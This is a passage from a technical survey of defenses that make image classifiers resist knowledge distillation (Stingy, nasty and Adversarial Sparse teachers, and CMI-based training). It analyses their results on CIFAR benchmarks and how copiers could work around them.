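The gradients suggest a better explanation. In each training step, the soft-label term moves the student's logit for class i in proportion to λT(p_i − q_i), where p_i is the target and q_i is the student's softened probability. With full soft labels, a higher temperature brings both values closer to uniform, so the gap between them shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T. The factor T² in the loss is based on this shrinkage. With truncated soft labels, the gap does not shrink, because the targets for the dropped classes stay at zero at every temperature.

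Suppose a classifier with 100 classes gives its top class a logit 9 higher than all the others, which makes it about 99% confident. An untrained student gives every class a probability of 0.01. With T = 20 and λ = 0.9, the soft-label term moves the student's logits as follows (positive values raise a logit).

| Class | Full soft label | Ten classes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | +0.10 | +2.49 |
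| Each of nine wrong classes that the teacher keeps | −0.001 | +1.52 |
| Each of the other 90 classes | −0.001 | −0.18 |

The true label also raises the correct class by 0.10 in both cases, so with full soft labels the teacher and the true label have about equal effect. With truncated labels, the soft-label term raises each of nine wrong classes about 15 times as strongly as the true label raises the correct one. The correct class still rises fastest, but a small network that fits these targets imprecisely can easily rank another kept class first.

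The cutoff between kept and dropped classes adds noise. The teacher's tenth- and eleventh-ranked classes may have almost the same logit, but at T = 20 the tenth gets a target of about 0.09 and the eleventh gets zero. A slight change in the image can swap their ranks.

Ma and colleagues are right that a student can do worse with a truncated soft label than with a hard one. But much of the harm comes from two settings the copier chooses, the high temperature and the heavy weight on the soft label.

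### The semantic nasty teacher

Two other designs went back to training the network. A nasty teacher moves its probabilities away from an ordinary network's in whatever direction increases the divergence. In *Adversarial Training of Anti-Distilled Neural Network with Semantic Regulation of Class Confidence*, Wang, Li and Li (2022) more directly targeted the information a student learns from. Ye, Hamidi and Yang call the result a semantic nasty teacher and describe it as an improved nasty teacher whose training disentangles the semantic relationships in the output logits.

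If the scores no longer follow the resemblance between classes, the student learns nothing useful about the image from a high second score. Training a network to produce such scores requires a measure of how closely two classes are related, which word vectors can provide without any images. A word vector is a list of numbers for a word, computed from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is close to 1 for related words. A training loss can then penalize high scores for classes whose names are close to the true class's name.

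Word vectors are an imperfect guide to which classes look alike. "Ray" is a fish in CIFAR-100, but in most text the word can also mean a beam of light or be a man's name. The defense also has to remove the correlation between similarity and score rather than reverse it. If scores reliably fell as similarity rose, a copier with the same public word vectors could undo the reversal.

### The Adversarial Sparse Teacher

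*Adversarial Sparse Teacher* (Yilmaz and Keles, 2024; journal version in *IEEE Access*, 2025) combined truncation with training. Yilmaz and Keles object that the Stingy Teacher only filters an ordinary network's outputs, whereas a trained teacher produces the altered outputs itself. This difference would matter if someone obtained the network file and could read all of its logits, but that person would already have a working copy and much less reason to distill it.

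The method starts with adversarial examples, images altered just enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An ordinary network with the teacher's architecture is used to generate them. Starting from a random point near each training image, the procedure takes 40 steps of size 0.01 in the direction that most increases the classification loss, keeping the total change to each pixel within 0.3. The teacher's output for the altered image usually has high scores for unrelated classes. Training then makes the teacher give some of these high scores to the original image too.

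If p is the teacher's output for the original image and t is its softened output for the altered one, with only the largest logits kept, the loss is

L = α τ² D(t, p_τ) + (1 − α) H(y, p)

The second term keeps the predictions right. D is a function that Yilmaz and Keles call the exponential predictive divergence:

D(t, p) = Σ_i exp(t_i) · (t_i − p_i)

For CIFAR-100, α is only 0.03, but τ is 20, so the factor in front of D is 12. The nasty teacher is trained to differ from an ordinary network, but its loss doesn't specify how. Yilmaz and Keles instead minimize both terms, so training has a definite target.

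D can be negative, so it is not a divergence, despite its name. For t = (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), an output equal to the target gives zero, but an output that puts all probability on the first class gives about −0.13. For a fixed target, D depends on the output only through −Σ_i exp(t_i) p_i. Minimizing D therefore raises a weighted sum of the probabilities, with weights that range from 1, for classes whose target is zero, to at most 2.72. The KL divergence would give the zero-target classes no weight. D's mild preference among classes probably explains why the trained outputs stay spread over many of them.

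Yilmaz and Keles also trained a version with KL divergence. Its outputs were sparser, but it was a worse classifier, with 67.25% accuracy on CIFAR-100 instead of 77.02%, and a worse defense, since its student reached 62.34% instead of 44.01%.

### What happens to output entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Yilmaz and Keles aim to raise it, on the theory that ambiguous outputs are harder for students to learn from. They measured it for CIFAR-100 classes 0 and 10. Their values fit base-10 logarithms, which give a maximum entropy of 2 for 100 classes. The values are so close to this maximum that the outputs must come from a high temperature.

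| Teacher | Entropy, class 0 | Entropy, class 10 | Divergence within class 0 | Divergence within class 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.998 | 1.998 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 |
| Nasty | 0.252 | 0.705 | 0.494 | 1.068 |
| Adversarial Sparse | 1.990 | 1.982 | 0.0024 | 0.0115 |

The Adversarial Sparse Teacher's entropy is far above the nasty teacher's but slightly below the ordinary network's. The abstract of "Adversarial Sparse Teacher" presents higher entropy as an effect of the method, but this is true only relative to the nasty teacher. The sample outputs show a nearly flat distribution with about six to eight false peaks and a higher peak at the true class.

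These peaks look small but can still mislead a student at a high temperature. In the 100-class example above, if the teacher gives a wrong class a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.01 at T = 20, the soft-label term initially raises that class's logit by 18 · 0.02 = 0.36, while the true label raises the correct class's logit by 0.10.

The measurements also complicate Ma and colleagues' explanation of the nasty teacher. The nasty teacher's outputs are indeed sparse, but the Adversarial Sparse Teacher's are almost as evenly spread as an ordinary network's, and its students do even worse than the nasty teacher's. A defense can therefore harm students without sparse outputs, and a few false peaks on an otherwise flat output can be enough.

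The last two columns come from comparing one image's output with the outputs of other images in the same class. The Adversarial Sparse Teacher gives all images of a class much the same false peaks. This may be a weakness, because a copier with labels could average the outputs for each class, find the peaks that recur and ignore them. Yilmaz and Keles did not test a student trained this way.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

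Yilmaz and Keles tested the Stingy, nasty and Adversarial Sparse teachers under the same conditions. The Stingy Teacher kept 2 of 10 classes on CIFAR-10 and 10 of 100 on CIFAR-100. The sparse targets used to train the Adversarial Sparse Teacher kept 2 classes on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, they kept 2 for ResNet-18 and 3 for ResNet-50. Students used the standard loss with a weight of 0.9 on the soft label and temperatures of 4 and 20. Results are student accuracies in percent.

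| Dataset and teacher | Student | Labels alone | Ordinary | Stingy | Nasty | Adversarial Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CNN | 86.64 | 87.76 | 83.11 | 82.98 | 79.82 |
| | ResNetC-20 | 92.37 | 92.27 | 67.98 | 88.54 | 87.08 |
| | ResNetC-32 | 93.41 | 92.94 | 74.08 | 90.07 | 88.70 |
| | ResNet-18 | 95.03 | 95.39 | 92.47 | 93.76 | 93.66 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ShuffleNetV2 | 72.10 | 74.38 | 50.49 | 65.01 | 4.37 |
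| | ResNet-18 | 78.28 | 79.12 | 55.30 | 74.68 | 44.01 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | ShuffleNetV2 | 72.10 | 74.00 | 46.46 | 67.14 | 26.32 |
| | ResNet-18 | 78.28 | 79.27 | 54.22 | 73.87 | 58.63 |
| | ResNet-50 | 77.55 | 80.03 | 54.14 | 75.99 | 46.62 |

Every student of a protected teacher did worse than the same student trained on labels alone. The Stingy Teacher harmed students more than the nasty teacher did in eight of the nine pairings, which supports the claim that truncation alone can defeat a standard student. On CIFAR-100, it lowered student accuracy by 21 to 26 percentage points. The Adversarial Sparse Teacher did more harm than the nasty teacher in all nine pairings, but more than the Stingy Teacher in only five. On CIFAR-10, deleting scores, as the Stingy Teacher does, did more harm than the Adversarial Sparse Teacher to every student except the CNN.

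With truncation, the two small ResNets lost 24 and 19 points, while the CNN lost only 3.5. The optimizer may be one reason. Yilmaz and Keles trained the CNN with Adam, which rescales gradients, and the ResNets with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, which is more sensitive to an oversized loss term. Network size must also matter, because ResNet-18 lost only 2.6 points with the same optimizer as the small ResNets.

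The collapse on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence of protection against a copier who has labels, because that copier can train without the teacher. An ordinary teacher raises the accuracy of any student in the table by at most 2.48 points, and in two cases it lowers accuracy slightly.

### Copiers with few labels or none

Yilmaz and Keles also tested copiers that had less data, which is closer to how real attackers work. With 50 labeled images per class from CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 student of an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 54.92% accuracy, a student of the nasty teacher 26.74% and a student of the Adversarial Sparse Teacher 2.34%. With 250 images per class, the same three students reached 76.79%, 67.42% and 18.20%. On CIFAR-10, with 50 images per class, they reached 39.30%, 31.91% and 17.52%.

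The comparison doesn't include a student trained on the same small sets without a teacher, so it doesn't show how much the ordinary teacher helped these copiers, or whether those with a protected teacher would have done better with no teacher.

In another test, the copier had all the training images but no labels, and trained on the teacher's outputs alone using the standard method. On CIFAR-100, the Adversarial Sparse Teacher's student reached 28.38% accuracy, compared with 73.60% for the nasty teacher's student and 79.32% for an ordinary teacher's. On CIFAR-10, the Adversarial Sparse Teacher's student reached 92.97%, 1.64 points below the teacher's 94.61%.

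Even the CIFAR-100 result depends on the student continuing to train on misleading soft labels rather than switching to the teacher's top predictions. Those predictions are probably almost all correct, because the teacher was trained on the same images with their labels.

### How sensitive the protection is

The Adversarial Sparse Teacher's strongest CIFAR-100 results require carefully chosen settings. Yilmaz and Keles varied the number of classes kept in the training targets while holding α at 0.03 and τ at 20, with ResNet-18 as both teacher and student.

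| Classes kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 77.07 | 77.02 | 76.65 | 77.40 | 77.29 | 77.12 | 77.61 |
| Student | 75.56 | 44.01 | 72.50 | 77.08 | 77.86 | 78.26 | 79.05 |

Keeping one class more or fewer raises the student's accuracy by about 30 points. At α = 0.035, the best protection is weaker but depends less on the number of classes kept. Students reach 52.46% with two classes, 54.96% with three and 62.32% with five. Without truncation, students do better than with labels alone at both values of α. So the adversarial images are not enough by themselves to prevent distillation, and sparse targets matter during training even though the finished teacher's outputs are not sparse.

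Yilmaz and Keles also tried 24 combinations of α, τ and two sparsity levels. Student accuracy ranged from 44.01% to 78.84%, with a median of about 71%. In four combinations, all with τ = 10, the student exceeded the 78.28% it reaches when trained on labels alone. The defense's weakness at τ = 10 may come from a mismatch with the student's temperature of 20, but lowering τ from 20 to 10 also cuts the weight ατ² to a quarter. Nobody has separated the two causes by keeping the teacher fixed and changing only the student's temperature.

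They chose the final setting with a score, the gap between teacher and student accuracy divided by the accuracy the teacher lost through the defense. The chosen setting scored 26.20. The 44.01% in the main table is therefore the best result of a search against one student with one training recipe. The protection did carry over to a different student, ShuffleNetV2, which fell to 4.37%. But the search selected for harm to a student with fixed settings, whereas a real copier will run a search of its own. (The score also fails for the ResNet-50 teacher, which gained 0.14 points of accuracy and would get a negative score for excellent protection.)

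### What a student can do about missing scores

A copier can recognize the Stingy Teacher immediately because most of its probabilities are exactly zero. Changing the temperature cannot restore the zeroed probabilities, but the copier can easily avoid the harm.

One way is to reduce the weight of the soft label. In the earlier example with 100 classes, lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.05 reduces the pull toward each wrong kept class from 1.52 to about 0.08 and raises the true label's pull toward the correct class to 0.94. Another way is to distill at T = 1, where the truncated label puts 99.9% of the probability on the top class and is almost a hard label. Either change should bring the student back to roughly the accuracy it would have had without a teacher, but it also gives up most of what the student could learn from the teacher.

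The student can benefit from the teacher only if it uses the ratios between the kept classes without learning that all other classes are impossible. Dropping the term −ln Q from the loss makes this possible. The loss then compares teacher and student only within M, and the true label alone determines how the student is trained on the other classes. If the teacher keeps ten classes out of 100, its output still shows which nine other classes an image most resembles.

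Alternatively, the copier can fill in the missing probabilities before raising the temperature. If it guesses 0.02 for each of the two missing classes in the four-class example, the target at T = 4 is about (0.44, 0.22, 0.17, 0.17), very close to the original (0.44, 0.22, 0.19, 0.14). The Stingy Teacher hides how much probability it removed, because the softmax rescales the kept classes to sum to 1, but even a rough guess helps. A guess of 0.005 for each missing class gives about (0.49, 0.25, 0.13, 0.13), which is much closer to the original than the unfilled (0.66, 0.34, 0, 0). A copier with labeled images can try several values and keep the one that gives the best student.

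No such correction recovers the order of the dropped classes for a given image. A copier might learn some of that order from slightly cropped or shifted versions of the image, since a class ranked eleventh may then move into the top ten. It isn't clear how much a student needs this information. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, list noise in the tail of the distribution among the reasons distillation fails in language models. If classifiers have the same problem, some of what the Stingy Teacher deletes is of little use to a student.

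These corrections follow from the loss, but Yilmaz and Keles did not test any of them. All their students used the standard loss with fixed settings. In 2025, Ye, Hamidi and Yang tried a wider range of student methods and found both the Stingy Teacher and the semantic nasty teacher distillable, though by small margins. They did not test the Adversarial Sparse Teacher.

### Evidence from language models

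Some evidence about truncated soft labels comes from work on distilling language models when the teacher's owner wants the student to succeed. A language model predicts the next token, usually a word or part of one, from a vocabulary of many thousands. Saving its full soft label for every position in a large training text would take an enormous amount of storage, so an obvious shortcut is to keep only the k most probable tokens.

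Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that this shortcut gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution. In the four-class example, keeping two classes and rescaling them raises 0.90 to 0.9375 and 0.06 to 0.0625, while the other classes drop to zero. Because the shortcut always overstates the classes it keeps and understates those it drops, the errors do not cancel out over many examples. A student that matches these targets becomes overconfident.

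Anshumann and colleagues found that when k is small, students can do worse than students trained on plain labels, as Ma and colleagues argued for classifiers. Truncation can therefore harm a student even when everyone involved wants distillation to work. Anshumann and colleagues also checked the bias in a small experiment on CIFAR-100.

To fix this, they choose the stored tokens at random. In the simplest version, they draw k times from the teacher's distribution and give each draw a weight of 1/k. With two draws from (0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01), the target is (1, 0, 0, 0) about 81% of the time and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) about 11% of the time. The fourth class appears in only about 2% of the targets. Individual targets differ from the full soft label, but on average they equal it. Because the gradient depends linearly on the target, it is also correct on average.

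A copier cannot use random sampling against a Stingy Teacher. Drawing a class with probability 0.01 requires the full distribution, which only the teacher has. The copier sees the same top classes however often it submits the same image, so more queries do not remove the bias. The success of random sampling confirms that top-k targets are biased, but it is weak evidence about whether a copier can work around truncation.

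Anshumann and colleagues discuss several simpler repairs for the missing probability, which are more relevant. A student can spread the remainder over the dropped tokens, assign it to the true label or treat all dropped tokens as one extra "ghost" token. In the four-class example, the ghost token would receive 0.04, and the student would have to match only the total for the dropped classes. These repairs require the size of the remainder but not its distribution. A service that returns raw top-k probabilities reveals that size, because the published numbers sum to less than 1. The Stingy Teacher hides it by rescaling, so a copier would have to estimate it first.

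## A stricter test of resistance and a measure of what outputs reveal (2024)

The designers of the early defenses mostly tested them by training students on the protected teacher with the standard loss. When the students did badly, the designers concluded that the teacher resisted distillation. Ma and colleagues had aimed for a nasty teacher that no student network could distill, but the failure of a single training method is weak evidence that a teacher meets that goal, because some methods also fail with ordinary teachers.

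For example, Zheng and Yang list results for a MobileNetV2 student of an unprotected ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The student reaches 64.60% accuracy when trained on labels alone, but only 58.58% with attention transfer, a method that matches the networks' internal activations. It reaches 67.35% with the standard distillation loss and 70.35% with decoupled knowledge distillation, which treats the true class and the wrong classes in separate terms. A test that used only attention transfer would have made this ResNet-50 look impossible to copy.

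### Distillable by any method

In 2024, En-Hui Yang and Linfeng Ye proposed a stricter test of resistance to distillation at the computer-vision conference ECCV. As Ye, Hamidi and Yang restate it, a teacher is distillable with respect to a given student if some distillation method, using only the teacher's inputs and outputs, makes the student more accurate than the same network trained alone with label smoothing. Yang and Ye reported that nasty teachers are distillable by this definition, because a suitable method makes their students more accurate than the label-smoothed student. Earlier attacks on nasty teachers had mostly shown how much of the lost accuracy a student could recover.

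The new definition favors the attacker, because a single successful method proves that a teacher is distillable. Failed attempts can't prove that it is undistillable, since another method might work, so a defender can only report which methods and students have failed so far.

The definition also sets no minimum margin, so a lead of 0.02 percentage points counts as much as a lead of two points. A lead of 0.02 points can easily be chance, since Zheng and Yang list standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.32 points between repeated runs of the standard loss on CIFAR-100. A verdict for or against resistance therefore needs many runs if it is based on a few hundredths of a point.

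### Why the baseline is label smoothing

Ye, Hamidi and Yang give two reasons for using label smoothing as the baseline. The first is that a teacher is of no use to a student that does equally well with label smoothing, as Müller and colleagues had pointed out earlier. The second is that distillation turns into label smoothing as the temperature approaches infinity.

The limit is easy to derive for the version of distillation that Zheng and Yang recommend, which softens only the teacher's output:

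L = H(y, q) + β KL(p_T ‖ q)

As T grows, the teacher's softened output p_T approaches the uniform distribution u, whatever the teacher returned. The divergence KL(u ‖ q) differs from the cross-entropy H(u, q) only by a constant, which has no effect on training. Dividing the loss by 1 + β then gives

(1 − ε) H(y, q) + ε H(u, q), with ε = β / (1 + β)

This is the label-smoothing loss. A weight of β = 1/9, for example, corresponds to ε = 0.1.

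A copier who can choose any temperature and weight can therefore always do about as well as the label-smoothed student, even with a harmful teacher. A defense can at best hold the copier to a tie, so a student that ends far below the baseline partly reflects poor tuning. (With sparse outputs, the limit is uniform over only the classes that the teacher keeps, but a copier can always ignore such a teacher and smooth the labels directly.)

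The argument does not apply to the standard loss, which also softens the student's output. At very high temperatures, that loss trains the student to match the teacher's logits. Zheng and Yang found that, for a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, standard distillation at T = 1 spread the student's probabilities more evenly than ordinary training did, as label smoothing does. At T = 4, it made them more concentrated than ordinary training did.

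### Conditional mutual information

The definition specifies what a defender must prevent, but not how to prevent it. To do so, the defender needs a way to measure how much a student that already has the labels can still learn from a teacher's outputs. *Conditional Mutual Information Constrained Deep Learning for Classification* (Yang, Hamidi and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a suitable measure for a different purpose, which was to describe how tightly a classifier groups its outputs for images of the same class.

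Let X be a random image, Y its true class and p_X the classifier's output for it. The mean output for class y is s_y = E[p_X | Y = y]. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the expected divergence of an output from the mean of its class:

CMI = E[KL(p_X ‖ s_Y)]

The name comes from information theory. If we draw a class Ŷ at random according to the classifier's probabilities, CMI equals I(X; Ŷ | Y), the amount of information Ŷ gives about the image X beyond its true class Y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

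In practice, one estimates CMI from n labeled images. The mean ŝ_y is the average of the outputs for the n_y images of class y, and the estimate averages the divergences from these means:

ŝ_y = (1 / n_y) Σ_{j: y_j = y} p_{x_j}

CMI ≈ (1 / n) Σ_j KL(p_{x_j} ‖ ŝ_{y_j})

The estimate is too low when there are few images per class, because each image pulls the mean toward itself. With one image per class, the estimate is always zero.

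CMI also measures how much of the teacher's behavior a student can match only by looking at the images. A student that ignores the images could answer from a table with one probability vector per class, looked up by label. The best vector for each class is the mean of the teacher's outputs for that class, and the average divergence that remains is exactly the CMI.

However, CMI does not separate useful detail from mistakes. If a classifier gives the true class 0.999 for one image but 0.001 for another, which it confidently assigns to the wrong class, CMI for the two images is about 0.69 nats, far more than small probabilities usually contribute. This may help explain why more accurate networks tend to have lower CMI. Yang and colleagues found that, among 18 networks trained on ImageNet, larger networks had lower CMI than smaller ones in the same family. When they divided CMI by a measure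 of how far apart the outputs of different classes are, the ratio had a correlation of 0.99 with the error rate.

### Two images of one class

A teacher with low CMI may still be informative once a copier changes the temperature. For example, a classifier with three classes might give two images of the first class the outputs (0.999, 0.0009, 0.0001) and (0.999, 0.0001, 0.0009). Both predictions are right and almost certain, but one image looks a little more like the second class and the other a little more like the third.

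The mean output is (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005). The divergence of the first output from it is

0.0009 · ln(0.0009 / 0.0005) + 0.0001 · ln(0.0001 / 0.0005) ≈ 0.0004 nats

The other output gives the same value by symmetry, so CMI is about 0.0004. The copier now raises the temperature with the power transform.

| Power | Temperature | Output for the first image | Probability on wrong classes | CMI (nats) |
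|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.999, 0.0009, 0.0001) | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 2 | (0.962, 0.029, 0.010) | 0.038 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 4 | (0.785, 0.136, 0.079) | 0.215 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 10 | (0.528, 0.262, 0.210) | 0.472 | 0.003 |

At a power of 0.25, CMI is about twenty times its published value. Lowering the power moves more probability to the wrong classes, which gives their differences more weight in CMI, but it also shrinks those differences. The ratio between the two wrong classes' probabilities is 9 in the published output, 1.7 at a power of 0.25 and 1.2 at a power of 0.1. CMI peaks where these two effects balance and falls to zero as every output becomes uniform.

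Real networks show the same pattern. Ye, Hamidi and Yang plotted CMI for three CIFAR-100 classes (beaver, orchids and motorcycle) using an ordinary ResNet-50, and each curve peaked at a power between 0.25 and 0.75. A defender who checked only the published outputs would miss most of the information a student can use.

The copier creates no information, because the published vectors already distinguish the two images, and do so equally well at every power. That distinction is worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats. CMI measures only the information that one randomly drawn class would reveal. This suits distillation, because the student's loss weights each class by its target probability, but the outputs can reveal more than CMI measures.

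Other transformations can expose more than temperature does. If the copier removes the true class and rescales the rest, the outputs become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and CMI rises to 0.37 nats, roughly a thousand times the published value. Decoupled knowledge distillation compares the wrong classes separately in this way, so a low CMI at every temperature would not by itself rule out copying by that method.

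### Teachers trained to be copied

The link between CMI and distillation came from research on improving students. *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information* (Ye, Hamidi and colleagues, 2024), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes a teacher trained to be as informative as possible. Its lead author is Linfeng Ye of the ECCV paper, not the Ye behind the Safe Distillation Box.

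The reasoning starts from the observation that a dog in a jungle and a dog in a desert have the same label but different surroundings. Ordinary training rewards a teacher only for the label, so the teacher has little reason to let anything else show in its probabilities. Ye and colleagues therefore trained teachers to maximize

average of ln p_x(y) + λ · CMI

where p_x(y) is the probability that the teacher gives to the true class. They started from an ordinary trained network, computed its mean output for each class and held these means fixed while they trained it further. On CIFAR-100, this took 20 passes over the data, with λ chosen from four values between 0.1 and 0.25.

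They tested the resulting teachers on CIFAR-100 with 12 teacher-student pairs and 11 distillation methods. The student improved in all 132 combinations, by 0.04 to 3.32 points, averaged over five runs. Many of those methods need the teacher's internal activations, which someone copying the model lacks. With the standard loss, which needs only the outputs, the gains ranged from 0.18 to 2.88 points. In the table, each arrow points from the ordinary teacher to the one trained for high CMI.

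| Teacher and student | Teacher accuracy (%) | Teacher CMI (nats) | Student, labels alone (%) | Student, standard loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, ResNet-20 | 72.34 → 72.09 | 0.158 → 0.443 | 69.06 | 70.66 → 70.84 |
| VGG-13, VGG-8 | 74.64 → 73.96 | 0.015 → 0.130 | 70.36 | 72.98 → 73.83 |
| ResNet-50, VGG-8 | 79.34 → 78.45 | 0.009 → 0.107 | 70.36 | 73.81 → 74.59 |
| ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 | 79.34 → 78.45 | 0.009 → 0.107 | 64.60 | 67.35 → 70.23 |

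The teachers became slightly less accurate and their students more accurate. The students' gains were smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 taught by a ResNet-34 rose from 71.03% to 71.54% and a MobileNetV2 taught by a ResNet-50 rose from 70.50% to 71.10%. Their teachers lost 1.69 and 1.19 points, respectively.

Students gained most from the high-CMI teacher when they had little data. When a ResNet-20 was trained on only 5% of the CIFAR-100 training images, its accuracy rose from 52.30% with an ordinary ResNet-56 teacher to 58.02% with the high-CMI version. With 75% of the images, it gained only 0.15 points. In a CIFAR-10 test, Ye and colleagues removed five of the ten classes from the student's training data. Students of the ordinary teacher never recognized a missing class, while students of the high-CMI teacher recognized one of them up to 84% of the time. This suggests that CMI matters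 most when someone copies a model using few images, although the experiments did not include a label-smoothed baseline.

Tuning the temperatures can also improve a student, so Ye and colleagues tested whether it helps as much as the extra training. They varied the teacher's and student's temperatures separately for three teacher-student pairs. The high-CMI teacher produced the better student at every combination, so softening an ordinary teacher's output does not achieve the same result.

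They also compared CMI with entropy, which Yilmaz and Keles had tried to raise in the Adversarial Sparse Teacher. Teachers trained with label smoothing or a reward for high entropy had evenly spread outputs but low CMI, and students learned less well from them than from high-CMI teachers. An output can be spread out but nearly the same for every image of a class, so that it adds little information to the label. This fits Müller and colleagues' earlier finding about label-smoothed teachers.

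CMI is a poor way to rank different teachers, though. The ordinary ResNet-50 has a lower CMI than VGG-13 but gives the same VGG-8 student higher accuracy. A higher CMI isn't always better, either. When Ye and colleagues stopped training a ResNet-34 early on ImageNet, its CMI was 0.996, compared with 0.865 for the teacher trained to maximize CMI, but its student reached only 71.25% accuracy because the early-stopped teacher was much less accurate. CMI is most informative for comparing versions of the same network with similar accuracy.

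Still, if raising CMI makes a teacher better for students, lowering it should make the teacher worse. The ordinary ResNet-50 already has a CMI of only 0.0085 nats in its published outputs on the training images, and students learn from it well. Little CMI is left to remove at T = 1, so a defense must also act on the softened outputs. CMIM, the 2025 training method, does this by penalizing the largest CMI across a chosen range of temperatures.

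### Low CMI as a defense of training images

Another group lowered CMI to protect the training data rather than the model. In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a classifier's responses to reconstruct images it was trained on, such as the face of a person enrolled in an access-control system. *Stealthy Shield Defense* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed making such attacks harder by changing a trained classifier's outputs without retraining it.

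The method computes the mean output of each class in advance from held-out images. For each query, it samples a class from a temperature-adjusted version of the original output. It then moves the output as close as possible to that class's mean, measured by KL divergence, within a limit on the total change to the probabilities. The limit grows with the entropy of the original output, so confident outputs barely change and uncertain ones can change a lot.

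Zhuang and colleagues tested the defense on a network that recognizes 1,000 celebrities. They measured an attack's success by how often a separate classifier recognized the right person in the reconstructed face. The defense cut the success rate of Mirror, an attack that uses the probabilities, from 18.0% to 3.2%. It cut the success rate of LOKT, which uses only the predicted class, from 50.2% to 1.2%, compared with 30.8% under the best competing defense.

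An attacker who sees only predicted classes can notice only changes in those classes, so the defense must have changed some predictions. The network's accuracy on test images fell from 92.1% to 87.1%. The competing defenses lost about as much because Zhuang and colleagues had tuned them to similar accuracy, but an owner who sells predictions may find this loss too large. Zhuang and colleagues did not test whether the altered outputs also hinder distillation.

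### What CMI leaves out

Zhuang and colleagues proved an identity that shows one large omission:

I(X; Ŷ | Y) = I(X; Ŷ) − I(Ŷ; Y)

CMI is how much the prediction reveals about the image minus how much it reveals about the true class. Minimizing CMI reduces this difference, but that does not by itself establish their conclusion that the first quantity falls and the second rises. A classifier that returned the same vector for every image would have a CMI of zero and be useless, so a training method based on CMI also needs a term that keeps the predictions accurate.

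The subtracted term, I(Ŷ; Y), is much larger than CMI in any good classifier. With 100 equally common classes and near-perfect predictions, it is close to ln 100, or 4.6 nats per image, more than 500 times the ordinary ResNet-50's CMI. Lowering CMI leaves this information available to a copier without labels. Such a copier can do well with an unprotected teacher: when Zheng and Yang trained students with their weighted method and no true labels, the students beat those trained with the standard loss and labels in five of seven pairs.

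CMI also does not measure similarity between classes when it is the same for every image of a class. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example returned (0.999, 0.0009, 0.0001) for every image of the first class. CMI would be zero at every temperature, because all the outputs would equal their mean. A copier could still raise them to the power 0.25, get (0.785, 0.136, 0.079) and learn that the first class resembles the second more than the third. Label smoothing would divide the remaining probability evenly between the two. A teacher with a CMI of zero can therefore still offer better targets than label smoothing, but experiments would have to show whether the improvement is large enough to make the teacher distillable.

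## Training a classifier to minimize conditional mutual information (2025)

In 2025, Ye, Hamidi and Yang used CMI to train a teacher that resists distillation. Their method, CMIM ("CMI minimized"), starts from an ideal case in which the teacher gives every image of a class the same probability vector. A student that already has the labels would learn nothing about individual images from such a teacher. Ye and colleagues argue that distilling it is much the same as label smoothing, whichever method the copier uses, so the student should do no better than one trained with label smoothing.

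### What identical outputs still teach

The argument needs an extra condition, because a teacher with a CMI of zero can still reveal which classes resemble each other. Distillation from it matches label smoothing only if each class's output vector gives every wrong class the same probability.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing*, measured how much it helps to train a classifier on the similarities between classes. During each pass over the training data, their method averages the network's outputs for the correctly classified images of each class. In the next pass, it uses that average as the soft label for the whole class, alongside the true label. On four datasets of closely related categories, the method beat ordinary label smoothing by an average of 1.0 percentage point.

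A fully collapsed teacher could therefore still be distillable by Yang and Ye's definition. The owner would lose little, because any copier with labels can compute the averages from its own network's outputs, as Zhang and colleagues did without a teacher.

Ye and colleagues also want each class's outputs to collapse to a vector close to the one-hot label. This makes resemblances between classes harder to see in the published probabilities, but someone copying the model can enlarge them again with the power transform.

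### The objective

Let p_{x,α} be the teacher's output for image x after the power transform with power α = 1/T, and let s_{y,α} be the mean of these transformed outputs over the images of class y. The CMI of one class at one power is

CMI_y(α) = E[KL(p_{X,α} ‖ s_{y,α}) | Y = y]

CMIM looks for network weights that minimize

E[H(Y, p_X)] + λ · max Σ_y P(y) · CMI_y(α_y)

where P(y) is the share of images in class y. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The maximum runs over a separate power α_y for each class, between 0 and an upper limit β.

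Separate powers for each class matter because an adaptive student with the labels could soften the teacher's outputs for beavers more than its outputs for motorcycles. Suppose one class has a CMI of 0.02 at a power of 0.25 and 0.01 at 0.75, while another has 0.01 at 0.25 and 0.02 at 0.75. A student that uses either power for both classes gets an average CMI of 0.015, but one that chooses a power for each class gets 0.02.

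The separate powers also simplify the problem. Each power affects only its own class, so the largest sum is the sum of the largest values:

E[H(Y, p_X)] + λ · Σ_y P(y) · max_α CMI_y(α)

For CIFAR-100, this replaces one search over 100 powers at once with 100 searches over a single power.

Yang and colleagues had already trained networks with a CMI penalty in 2023, but their aim was to make the networks more accurate. They penalized only the outputs at T = 1 and added a term to keep the outputs of different classes apart. CMIM drops that term and relies on the cross-entropy to separate the classes.

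### A soft maximum over the powers

The power with the highest CMI shifts as the network learns, and finding it for every class at every training step would be slow. Ye and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

M_y = (1/ω) · ln[ (1/β) ∫ exp(ω · CMI_y(α)) dα ], with α running from 0 to β

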